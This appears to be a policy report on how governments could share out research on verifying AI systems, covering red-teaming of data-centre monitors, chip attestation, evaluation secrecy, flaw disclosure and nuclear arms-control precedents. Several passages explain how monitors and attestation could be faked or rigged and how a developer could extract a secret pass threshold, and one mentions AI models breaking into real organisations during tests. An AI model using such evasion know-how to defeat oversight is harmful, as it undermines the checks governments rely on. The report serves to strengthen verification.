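The following allocation illustrates how to apply these questions to four research topics. The ratings are judgements, and a government with different secrets or staff could reasonably rate the topics differently.

| Research topic | Harm from a leak | Need for a common format | Scarcity of skills | Need for independent checking | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
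| Statistical standards for tests | Low | High | Low | Medium | Write one standard together |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Low | High | High | High | Agree on a format, then have some teams build and others attack |
| Red-teaming of data-centre monitors | High for unfixed flaws | Medium | High | High | Agree on the test plan, then attack separately |
| Tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities | High for some tasks | High for results | High | High | Keep the most dangerous tasks among close allies and divide the rest |

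*Statistical standards* are the easiest part to do together. Two institutes that count repeated questions differently can take the same test run with no failures and report bounds on the failure rate that differ by a factor of ten. The arithmetic isn't secret and most countries have statisticians, so governments have little reason not to agree on one method. Each institute can check the method by running it on simulated data with a known failure rate.

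*Zero-knowledge proofs* require rarer skills, and a country without cryptographers in this field would gain little by starting its own project. Secrecy is less of a problem because most designs are public, and Anthropic has open-sourced FlashProve. The governments should decide together what a proof must show and which kind of commitment it uses, since a verifier in one country must be able to check a proof from another. One or two teams could then build systems while cryptographers elsewhere try to make a false proof that passes. If a government's best attack would reveal how its intelligence agencies break codes, it would have to do that testing alone.

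Only some of the work in *red-teaming of data-centre monitors* is sensitive, although the brief's conditions would probably leave all of it to each government. Governments can agree openly on what a monitor should detect and how to score it. Every government that will have to rely on the monitor should then have its own team attack it, because a team from the country that built it might leave out the best attack. The teams could share their scores widely but share the details of unfixed flaws with very few people.

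Governments have to divide *tests for dangerous abilities* most finely. AISI has made great progress on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that this work could help the AI Office enforce the AI Act. An institute can share its general method and results without sharing the most dangerous tasks. A close ally with the right clearances could rerun a sample of those tasks.

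These ratings can change quickly. In early 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues thought independent groups should develop some tests of cyber misuse, because much of the information needed wasn't classified. They warned that such answers would change as AI advanced. Since then, AI models have broken into real organisations during tests, and the United States has ordered a classified measure of hacking ability. A government might now reasonably keep more of its cyber tasks secret.

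### Where to draw the lines

Governments that decide to split a topic can do so in several ways.

The simplest way to split the research is *by method*. Britain might work on auditing models while the United States works on cryptographic proofs. People with similar skills then work together and rarely have to hand work to another country. But if only one country understands a method, no other country can check it. The methods also have to fit together. In the running example, the evaluators and the people who check the data centre's records have to use the same commitment to the weights, and two countries working separately might choose different ones.

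A split *by risk* would make one country responsible for the risk of biological weapons and another for the risk of hacking. It suits tests with dangerous content, because governments already have experts with clearances in each area. It makes little sense for taps or proofs, which work the same way whatever the model's dangerous abilities are. Each country might end up building its own taps and proofs.

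Governments could also split the work *by stage*, so that one country designs a method, another attacks it and a third turns it into a standard. The Oxford brief suggests a similar split for evaluations, in which AISI would lead research into new methods and the AI Office would focus on standardising them and fitting them into regulation. It has no separate stage for attacking the methods, and that is probably the most important stage to add for verification. Splitting by stage means designers don't judge their own work, but it can be slow because the country writing the standard can't do much until the others have finished.

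With a split *by lead country*, one government is responsible for everything in a topic, so everyone knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. The network's joint test of agents worked roughly like this, but some contributing countries could not check the results.

Governments would probably do best to split most verification research by method, and then split each method by stage, with the designers and attackers in different countries. For example, Britain could design a tap, and Norway could try to defeat it while the EU AI Office drafts the reporting format. Governments could split work by risk only for tests with dangerous content. If the field really has only about 15 full-time engineers, they can't do all this for every method at once, and two methods that someone has seriously tried to break would be better than five that nobody has.

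### What keeps a split working

Governments need to know who is doing what. A shared register could list each project's question, method, lead, expected finishing date and independent checker. Milton counts fewer than a dozen projects in the field, so the first version would fit on a page.

Most of the register would not be very sensitive. Thurnherr sorts information into three tiers. Research agendas and open questions are in the tier that institutes should share by default, partly because sharing them could reduce unnecessary duplication. Detailed test methods are in the middle tier, where institutes decide case by case, and access to unreleased models is in the most restricted tier. For a secret project, the register could give only a broad topic and a contact. Some projects would have to stay out of the register, so a gap in it wouldn't prove that nobody was working on the problem.

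Thurnherr also sees two risks in sharing research plans. Institutes might all adopt the same approach, and an institute might find it harder to change a plan it has announced. The register should therefore show when each entry was last reviewed, and nobody should need permission to start a second project on the same question.

The participants also need common formats. According to AISI, members of the international network agree that report templates help others repeat an evaluation, but do not agree on how flexible the templates should be. A short compulsory section might be a reasonable compromise. It could contain the commitment to the model's weights, any filters in use, the date, the evaluator's level of access, the number of independent trials and the number of failures. Evaluators could organise the rest of the report as they liked.

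Each project needs a lead, and the governments should agree what the lead will deliver and by when. The commitment should be specific enough that others can plan around it and tell whether it has been met, such as "publish a tap's design and its detection rate on one rack by June" rather than "lead on hardware".

The most ambitious step is mutual recognition, in which a government accepts another's result without repeating the work. The Oxford brief lists it as a form of collaboration on interpreting evaluations. Governments have to specify whether they are recognising a test's measurement, the interpretation of that measurement, or any decision about the model's release. Two governments can agree that a model fails less than once in a thousand uses and still disagree about whether that is safe enough. Thurnherr and colleagues expect Britain and the EU to want different thresholds for some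 risks. Governments should begin by recognising each other's measurements and make their own decisions about release.

Verification is meant to avoid taking anyone's word, so accepting another government's measurement seems to conflict with its purpose. Governments can reduce the conflict by rerunning a random sample of the other government's tests. Sixty reruns would probably find an error if 5 per cent of the results were wrong, so even a small team could do it. The team would still need access to the same model, and rival governments would also need proof that it was the same one.

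No government seems close to full recognition of another's test results. Britain and Canada want common standards partly "to enable recognition", but they mean recognition of security practices, not test results. The EU and Britain plan to launch a digital partnership in 2027 that could cover AI safety. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reports that its structure is still undecided and that both sides want to protect their "regulatory autonomy". The partnership would be an obvious place for a modest agreement on report formats and shared measurements, which would respect that autonomy.

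### A regulator and a research institute

The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) explains that the AI Office oversees and enforces the AI Act and supervises general-purpose models. The Office can investigate a company for breaking the rules, while AISI is a research body that depends on companies' goodwill.

If a company lets AISI test an unreleased model and AISI finds a serious flaw, telling the AI Office could lead to an investigation of the company, which might then refuse to give AISI its next model. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares too much of it. But if AISI doesn't share the finding, the AI Office may spend months looking for a flaw that its British colleagues already know about.

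The two institutions also need different kinds of evidence. A research institute can publish results from an experimental method with caveats, but a regulator needs evidence that will survive a challenge from the company's lawyers. The regulator may therefore prefer an older method that more people have tested.

AISI and the AI Office can avoid much of this difficulty by working together on methods instead of particular companies' secrets. The Oxford brief suggests joint evaluations of models after release, when there is less confidential information to protect. Models with public weights are better still, because neither institution needs a company's permission to test them. This wouldn't help with a flaw in an unreleased model. In that case, the two institutions and the companies would need to agree in advance on what AISI may pass on.

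The gap in experience between AISI and the AI Office has narrowed. When the brief came out, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, but the AI Office has since run tests in the network's exercise on agents.

### Unequal access to models

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so other governments can't easily do work that depends on unreleased models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with such companies could specialise in tests that need deep access. These institutes might even run the most critical tests for other countries' institutes.

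That would save a lot of work, but even AISI lost its access for 17 days in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. If AISI had been testing those models for ten other governments, they would all have had to wait too.

An institute that tests models for others should therefore have a written promise of access from the company and, if possible, from the company's government. Institutes without access can concentrate on statistical standards, proof systems and data-centre monitors, which they can develop using models whose weights are public. Of the four topics in the worked example, only the tests for dangerous abilities depend heavily on access to the latest models, and institutes can develop many of even those tasks without it.

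### When a lead drops out

A government may abandon its part of the work because it runs out of money, loses an election or changes its mind. It may have good reasons. ARIA cancelled or redirected much of its Safeguarded AI programme within about two years, largely because AI was advancing quickly.

Current agreements offer little protection. The British and Norwegian statement, for example, creates no legal obligations and makes cooperation subject to available resources. These terms are normal for such a document, but another government shouldn't base a five-year research plan on it.

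The harm from a country withdrawing depends on how the governments have split the work. Suppose three countries each have an independent 80 per cent chance of finishing their part. If each is developing one stage of the same method, all three must finish, and the chance of that is 51 per cent (0.8^3). If each is developing a different method and any one would be enough, the chance that at least one finishes is over 99 per cent. The running example falls between these two cases, because a verifier needs more than one method but has some choice about which.

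If each stage had a deputy that also had an 80 per cent chance of being able to finish the work, each stage would succeed 96 per cent of the time, and the chance of completing all three would rise from 51 to 88 per cent. The deputy wouldn't have to duplicate the research while the lead was still working, but it would need up-to-date copies of the code, designs and test records, the right to use them, and at least one person who understands them. The Oxford brief suggests that AISI and the AI Office jointly pay for researchers to spend time at both institutions. A researcher who had spent six months with the lead would be well placed to take over.

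## How can sensitive work be protected without losing its results?

A deputy can take over a project only if it already has the lead's code, designs and test records. When the work is sensitive, the lead may not want to share these with anyone. But if the lead works entirely alone, which the Oxford brief calls separation, no other government can use or check the results. Governments can usually do better by protecting only the part of a project that would do harm if it leaked.

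### What a leak would do

| Material | What a leak could do | When it stops being sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Teach someone to make a weapon, or let a developer train its model to pass | When the institute retires the questions, or never if the answers are dangerous |
| Unfixed flaws in chips and monitors | Help a cheat defeat the device | When owners have fixed or replaced every copy |
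| Company secrets, such as weights | Give away the model and make the company refuse the next test | When the model is obsolete or the company publishes it |
| Intelligence about other states | Expose the informant or satellite behind it | Often not for decades |

A software flaw may stop being sensitive within weeks, once users have installed an update, but a flaw in a chip's silicon can last as long as the chip does. A company can agree to release its own secrets, so sometimes a government only has to ask. An intelligence agency is more likely to refuse, because even a conclusion can expose a source. For example, if only one engineer knew about a hidden rack of chips, accusing the company of having it would identify the engineer as the source.

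A project often mixes sensitive and harmless material. Suppose a British team discovers how to fake a chip's attestation, its signed report on the software it is running. The trick is dangerous until the manufacturer fixes the chip, and the team used design documents that belong to the manufacturer. But the team's general method for testing attestation could help everyone, and classifying the whole project would keep that method secret too.

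### Method, result and existence

A government can hide how it did a piece of work, what it found, or that the project exists. These kinds of secrecy have very different effects on other governments' plans.

Suppose Britain is trying to defeat a particular network tap and Canada is thinking of doing the same. If Britain hides only its method, Canada learns whether the tap failed and can decide whether the finding needs a second check. If Britain also hides the result, Canada still knows someone is working on the question and can ask for access, study another tap, or deliberately repeat the work. If Britain hides the whole project, Canada can avoid repeating it only by luck.

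When a field is small, governments can't rely on chance to avoid duplicating each other's secret research. If there are 20 topics worth studying in secret and two governments each pick five at random, there is an 81 per cent chance that both will pick at least one of the same topics.

Governments should therefore hide a project's existence only when knowing about it would reveal something sensitive. For example, a project on faking reports from a certain Chinese chip would reveal to Beijing that another government had obtained the chip. Even then, a vaguer title such as "attestation" may be enough to avoid revealing this.

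Two governments can also compare secret lists of projects without exchanging them, using a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Each government scrambles its project titles with a secret key and sends the scrambled titles to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a title on both lists ends up as the same code, while the other titles stay unreadable. The governments would need to pick their titles from a common list, because even a small difference in wording would hide a match.

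A dishonest government could enter all 20 topics and learn the other's entire list. The method therefore suits allies who want to avoid waste, but not rivals.

A security agency can also publish its research questions without revealing what it knows. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, has added a chapter on AI to its research problem book. But if an agency publishes only questions, an outsider may spend a year on a problem the agency has already solved.

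### Ways to share part of the work

An institute can publish its method but withhold the test items. For a test of biological knowledge, it could explain how experts chose the questions, how many there were and how markers scored the answers. Other governments could then check the statistics, but not the quality of the questions. If the institute also published a cryptographic commitment to the questions before the test, a reviewer with the right clearance could later confirm that it hadn't dropped any that gave unwelcome results.

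Sharing only a verdict protects more, and arms-control researchers have built "information barriers" that do this for nuclear warheads. But repeated verdicts can reveal a secret. Suppose a model passes if it scores below a secret threshold between 0 and 100, and the developer can submit versions whose scores it can predict. By submitting a version that scores in the middle of the remaining range each time, the developer can find the threshold to within a point in seven attempts. Governments that keep a threshold secret should therefore limit how many verdicts a developer can get.

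Exchanging cleared staff provides much better evidence than sharing only a verdict. A visitor can read the questions and transcripts, notice if the team has ignored an inconvenient result, and report only the agreed conclusion back home. Unlike an inspection program, though, the visitor will remember what they saw. Their colleagues at home also have to trust a judgement they can't examine, so it would be better to send two people who write down their conclusions separately.

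Researchers who find a security flaw usually delay disclosing it. They tell the manufacturer first and publish after a deadline, often 90 days, which keeps the manufacturer from putting off the repair indefinitely. Flaws in chips can take longer. Researchers told Intel about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws in the middle of 2017, and the public learned of them in January 2018. By then, more than one team had found Meltdown independently, so other people may know about a flaw even while it is kept secret.

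### Who gets the restricted version

The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 combines several of these tools. Besides the Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, the Cabinet Office announced work on common standards meant for "broad uptake", which would be difficult if the standards were secret. Regular exchanges will cover new AI abilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The announcement includes neither a restricted channel for these exchanges nor a promise to publish them.

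It makes sense to reserve the secure channel for sensitive reports, because fewer people can use it. The two governments should also say which exchanges they intend to publish. Otherwise cautious officials will probably treat everything as sensitive.

A restricted channel for sharing research usually follows an existing alliance, whose members may not be the ones who need it. One such group is Pax Silica, which the United States set up to protect its lead in important technologies. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying "sensitive technologies" in the supply chains for very advanced AI. The term covers goods, software and knowledge, including anything whose theft or illicit transfer could give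 a hostile actor a significant military advantage. The signatories also plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

The reported terms could easily affect verification research, though they don't mention it. Knowledge of an unfixed flaw in an American AI chip is sensitive under almost any definition, so a signatory might refuse to describe the flaw to a government outside the group, even if that government relies on the chip's reports to verify an agreement.

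The table compares the signatories with the Five Eyes and with NAAIMES, the international network for testing AI.

| Government | NAAIMES | Five Eyes | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Union, France, Kenya | Yes | No | No |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | No |
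| India, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes |

Only three governments belong to all three groups. If British engineers found a flaw in a shared monitor, they could tell Canada through the Five Eyes, but they would need another arrangement to tell France, which has run tests for the network. Pax Silica is wider than the declaration. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes criticism that it is non-binding and leaves out Canada.

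The Chinese view is hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain. If governments want China to eventually accept a verification method, they should probably not develop it under this declaration.

### An unclassified framework that stayed secret

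The United States has kept more of its system for testing AI models secret than it seems to need. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June for testing models' hacking abilities. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself isn't, yet the White House didn't publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the White House didn't disclose when companies would start using the framework.

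Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published ones. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who submits a model, who decides, and how a company can object. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are among the companies with the most to gain from influencing the process, reviewed a draft of the framework. Open-source developers mostly got no preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

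In September, a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed its unresolved points in *The Many Open Questions*. One was whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters a great deal to institutes like AISI, which lost access to new American models for 17 days in September. Unless American officials have explained the rule privately, an ally can't plan its research around it. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the order sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive early access to models.

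The White House could publish the procedure and these criteria while keeping the test tasks and thresholds secret. It could also let a cleared team from an ally rerun a sample of the tests, which would give at least one other government a reason to believe the verdicts.

### A finding that allies confirmed without details

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that internet security depends on. The companies told the US government first. Over four days in December, the public learned a little more at a time:

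- On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. It gave no details.
- On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.
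- On 5 December the companies identified themselves in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

The finding's existence and a small part of the result are now public, but the method is still secret. Most people can protect themselves without knowing the rest. The companies and the US government recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which the companies say don't have these weaknesses. This advice is useful because a replacement already exists. If a data-centre monitor had a serious flaw and no replacement, governments could only advise each other to stop relying on it.

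The value of Britain's confirmation depends on what the NCSC did, which Martin's report doesn't specify. Suppose an outsider gives the American warning a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken. If British mathematicians checked the finding themselves, and would catch a mistake nine times out of ten, their confirmation lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they only read the American account and found it convincing, the chance may stay close to 10 per cent. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, but the office presumably relied on the NCSC, so its agreement isn't a separate check.

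The NCSC could have made its confirmation more informative without naming an algorithm, for instance by saying whether its own staff had reproduced the finding. An ally could also test some weaknesses privately by encrypting a random message with a key that nobody else has and asking the discoverer to read it. Success would convince the ally without revealing the method, though the ally would have to know which algorithm to use. The test wouldn't work for a weakness that reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves the attack impractical.

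Governments can agree about a finding and still respond to it differently. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, and the two companies plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. It may have good reasons, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. But a government can't judge whether waiting until 2030 is safe unless it knows about the finding.

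This affects AI verification directly, because signed reports from chips and many cryptographic proofs rely on the kinds of mathematics that researchers try to break. A government outside the classified channel can't tell whether its design uses one of the weak algorithms. It may also wonder whether governments inside the channel could use the weakness to forge a report. It makes sense to use the post-quantum standards in new verification equipment from the start.

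The secrecy may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and every capable rival learned from the announcements that there was something to look for. The joint statement endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. So withholding the details probably gives defenders time that they need to use.

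### Accepting another country's certificate

Governments already accept some of each other's security tests without seeing all the details. Common Criteria is an international standard for testing products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes what its product should protect and which threats it should resist.
2. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that description.
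3. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
4. Other members of the recognition arrangement, which has roughly 30, accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

The certification body publishes a summary, while the laboratory's full report, which may contain company secrets and details of attacks, stays confidential. To check that members do this properly, experts from other countries periodically observe how a certification body handles a real case.

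The members also limit what they accept. The standard has seven levels of scrutiny, and since 2014 general recognition has covered only the lowest two. At the second level, the laboratory checks only whether the product resists an attacker with basic skills and resources. Recognition can extend to the fourth level for types of product whose requirements the members have written together. Some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves for products such as smart cards, which suggests that a smaller group with more experience of each other's laboratories can accept more.

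AI institutes could copy much of this for test software, programs that compute commitments, and measurements of a model's failure rate. They could publish a summary, keep the dangerous items confidential, and occasionally let other institutes watch a real evaluation. The requirements they write together could gradually cover more demanding tests.

The arrangement is poorly suited to equipment that has to withstand a hostile state. Certificates are generally recognized only up to a level that assumes a far weaker attacker, and China is not a member. A certificate also applies to a particular version of a product, and evaluations can take months, while AI companies change their models much more often. Certification might not have revealed the weaknesses announced in December either, because Common Criteria does not cover the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms.

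### When the flaws are secret

Everyone who relies on a verification device benefits from knowing how it can fail. Suppose Britain and Norway use the same network tap and a British red team finds a way past it. If Britain tells nobody, Norway will keep accepting readings that a cheat could fake. And if Norway knows that Britain keeps such findings secret, it has reason to distrust the tap even when the red team has found nothing.

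Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the tap has a serious flaw, and the red team would find it 80 per cent of the time. If the team always publishes what it finds, a report of no flaws lowers the chance to about 12 per cent. If it never publishes flaws, its silence leaves the chance at 40 per cent, and Norway learns nothing from the red team's work. The companies' joint statement makes a similar point about cryptography, that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Outsiders can treat a device's survival as evidence that it is secure only if they would have heard about a failure.

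A government may also be tempted to keep a flaw secret so that it can exploit it. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it for spying and other operations, and published the rules in 2017. If the flaw is in a device that governments use to check each other, keeping it secret preserves a way to cheat, and a rival could reasonably assume that this is the reason for the secrecy.

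The governments that rely on a device could instead agree on rules like these before anyone attacks it:

- The red team gives full details of each flaw to every government that relies on the device.
- It publishes the number of unfixed flaws, how serious they are and how long they have been open, but not how to exploit them.
- It publishes a commitment to each report, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it later.
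- The builder has a deadline to fix the flaw, perhaps 90 days for software and longer for hardware. If it misses the deadline, the governments stop using the device for any check that the flaw could defeat.

Publishing even the number of serious flaws would show potential cheats that it is worth looking for one. That risk seems acceptable, because a state that wanted to cheat would look anyway. Giving full details to a rival that also relies on the device is riskier, since the rival could exploit the flaw before it is fixed. Both sides should therefore suspend the affected check as soon as they share the flaw, and use another method until they have fixed it.

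## How did nuclear arms control share out verification research?

In nuclear arms control, governments have already had to develop verification equipment with rivals and with countries that were not allowed to know their secrets. Four projects divided this research in quite different ways.

| Project | Who set the agenda | Who did what | What stayed secret | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | Diplomats gave a mandate and scientists planned the work | Each country ran its own stations, and a few ran data centres | States' records of their own nuclear tests | 1976–1996 |
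| Joint Verification Experiment | The US and Soviet governments | Both sides measured both explosions | The design of the bombs | 1987–1990 |
| Support programmes for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency | Member states volunteer for tasks | What states declare to the agency | Since 1977 |
| UK–Norway Initiative | A joint planning team | Joint design, with one prototype built in each country | Everything about real warheads | From 2007 |

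### Twenty years of practice before a treaty

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. To verify a ban on underground tests, governments need sensitive instruments in many places and a way to tell explosions from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which was never built. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the Soviet experts expected about 20 events a year that only an inspection could explain, while the Americans expected 100. When the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain banned most nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground tests because they had no satisfactory way to check for them.

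After another meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part in its early sessions. They had to specify a monitoring system, but didn't have to decide whether to ban tests or whether anyone was cheating. This narrow task probably helped them keep working while the political talks were stuck.

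The experts designed a system with two levels of data. Every station would routinely send a short summary of each signal it detected, including its arrival time and strength. If an event looked suspicious, a country could ask for the much larger full recording. The network device described earlier is similar, in that it sends hashes to a verifier and leaves the full messages with the company. Its purpose is to keep those messages secret, whereas the seismologists were mainly dealing with slow telex lines.

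The group then tried out the system three times:

| Test | Stations | Data centres | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | 3 | Equipment and formats needed more standardisation |
| 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | 4 | The final system should have only one data centre |
| 1995–2000 | 133 in 60 countries by the end | 1 | The system could run every day and pass to a permanent organisation |

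In 1991, centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, all analysed the same data and took turns merging their four lists of events. After seven weeks of this duplicated work, the governments learned that they didn't need to pay for four permanent centres.

Countries contributed what they could afford. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that their Norwegian institute, NORSAR, had too little money to host a data centre, so it concentrated on getting more information from each cluster of seismometers. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all 20 years, so this is an insider's account. NORSAR also developed a better way to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. The method lays a grid over the map and calculates, for every point, when a tremor there would have reached each station. If enough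 real signals match the times calculated for one point, the software reports an event. The software used in 1991 wasn't good enough for the third test, so the United States paid a contractor to extend the Norwegian method to the whole globe.

The United States also paid for the third test's data centre, which had about 50 staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. That made everyone dependent on one government. But about ten people from other countries spent periods working there alongside the Americans, and the United States later gave the software and its documentation to the treaty organisation in Vienna. A country that leads part of the AI verification research could promise a similar handover from the start.

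For the first ten years, the Soviet Union wanted to move slowly. In July 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, its ambassador proposed exchanging far more of the full recordings. The group could act on this quickly because it already had a design to revise. Governments drew heavily on the group's work when they negotiated a complete test ban between 1994 and 1996.

The treaty still isn't in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't. The monitoring network runs anyway and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The organisation in Vienna distributes the data but leaves each member state to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. Norway relies on NORSAR for that judgement. Members therefore share the data but duplicate the work of interpreting it, much as the Oxford brief recommends for AI evaluations whose methods are uncertain.

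The group's work on seismology left a large gap, however, because the treaty also uses infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. According to Ringdal and colleagues, no existing infrasound station was suitable in 1996, and the organisation had to build all 60 from scratch. Governments that work together only on testing AI models' behaviour may be similarly unprepared if they ever need to monitor data centres.

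Secrecy also made it hard to know how well the seismologists were detecting tests. The United States had paid for NORSAR's instruments largely to monitor Soviet tests, and neither superpower published complete records of its own. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that a comparison of NORSAR's recordings with both countries' records after the Cold War showed it had detected every test. Researchers on AI verification can measure their detection rate sooner by planting violations in a test data centre.

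### Two countries measure the same explosion

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They didn't ratify the treaty for years because they disagreed about how to verify it, and some Americans suspected that Soviet tests exceeded the limit.

Geology was part of the problem. The relatively young rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the old, stable rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits more of it. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore registers as larger on distant seismometers than an equal one in Nevada.

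In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The two sides decided to hold one nuclear test in each country and have both teams measure each test on site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

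The American team used a method called CORRTEX, which relies on a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The method measures the shock in the rock, so it doesn't require looking inside the bomb.

The two explosions had similar yields, but NORSAR, a seismic station in Norway, recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so the difference of 1.8 corresponds to about 60 times as much ground motion after correcting for distance. A verifier who judged Soviet tests by the Nevada scale would have accused the Soviet Union of far exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. NORSAR also measured another kind of seismic wave that local geology distorts less, and its estimate from those waves was consistent with the limit.

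Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. They had argued for more than a decade, but the experiment took only nine months from the summit where they agreed on it to the second explosion. The two governments already had test sites and instruments, which must have helped.

Whereas the seismologists in Geneva split the work, the two sides deliberately duplicated the measurements, because neither would have accepted the other's figure alone. Each side could also promote its own method. In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House called CORRTEX "our preferred method" and said that the results should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

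Reruns of AI models need similar calibration because different chips round numbers differently. Two governments could run the same known model on each other's equipment before accusing anyone of cheating. As in 1988, this would show how accurate a method is when both sides cooperate, but not whether a government determined to cheat could defeat it.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications" with American nuclear physicists. Those contacts may have helped later cooperation most, but friendly relations can also make inspectors less vigilant, as British and Norwegian researchers later noticed.

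### An agency that publishes its needs

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states don't divert material to weapons. It doesn't have the money or laboratories to invent all the equipment its inspectors use, so it publishes lists of the research it needs. Member states volunteer for tasks and pay for them through support programmes. The United States started the first of these in 1977, and more than 20 governments have one today. One country might develop a new seal or camera while another trains inspectors or lends the agency an expert.

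The main advantage is that the people who will use the equipment decide what is worth developing. But the agency can't force anyone to volunteer, so important but unattractive tasks may be delayed. The country that supplies a device may also later be inspected with it, so the agency needs someone else to check it for hidden weaknesses.

AI verification has no inspectorate that could write such a list. The international network of AI institutes could write one for testing, and a group of governments that wants to monitor data centres could write another. A list would cost less than a joint laboratory, and it would show a small country where its few specialists would be most useful.

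### A box that shows only red or green

In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying together how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another country had dismantled a warhead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from sharing knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons and Norway from seeking it. A radiation detector can identify plutonium by its gamma rays, but the full reading would also reveal the exact mix of plutonium isotopes, which a country may want to keep secret.

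The two countries therefore developed an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and reveals only whether it passes:

1. The host, the country with the warhead, places a sealed container in front of the detector.
2. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays.
3. A small computer compares them with criteria that both sides agreed beforehand.
4. A green light shows that the declared material is present, and a red light shows that it is missing or that there is too little of it.
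5. The device deletes all the readings.

The host has to be sure the device leaks nothing. A hidden memory chip could store the readings, or tiny changes in the timing of the light could transmit them. The inspector needs to know that the light shows the true result, because a rigged device could show green for anything. It could work perfectly in every trial and give false results only after receiving a secret radio signal.

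The inspector has no good reason to believe a green light from a device the host built alone, and the host can't safely let the device near a warhead if the inspector built it alone. Examining the device afterwards doesn't solve this, because the host may refuse to hand over a computer that has just processed secret data.

In *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), Norway and the United Kingdom describe a measuring device they designed together. Each country built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts, arranged in modules that are easy to swap. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module and then take the removed one away for examination. After the measurement, the inspector can still examine every module except the one that processed the data.

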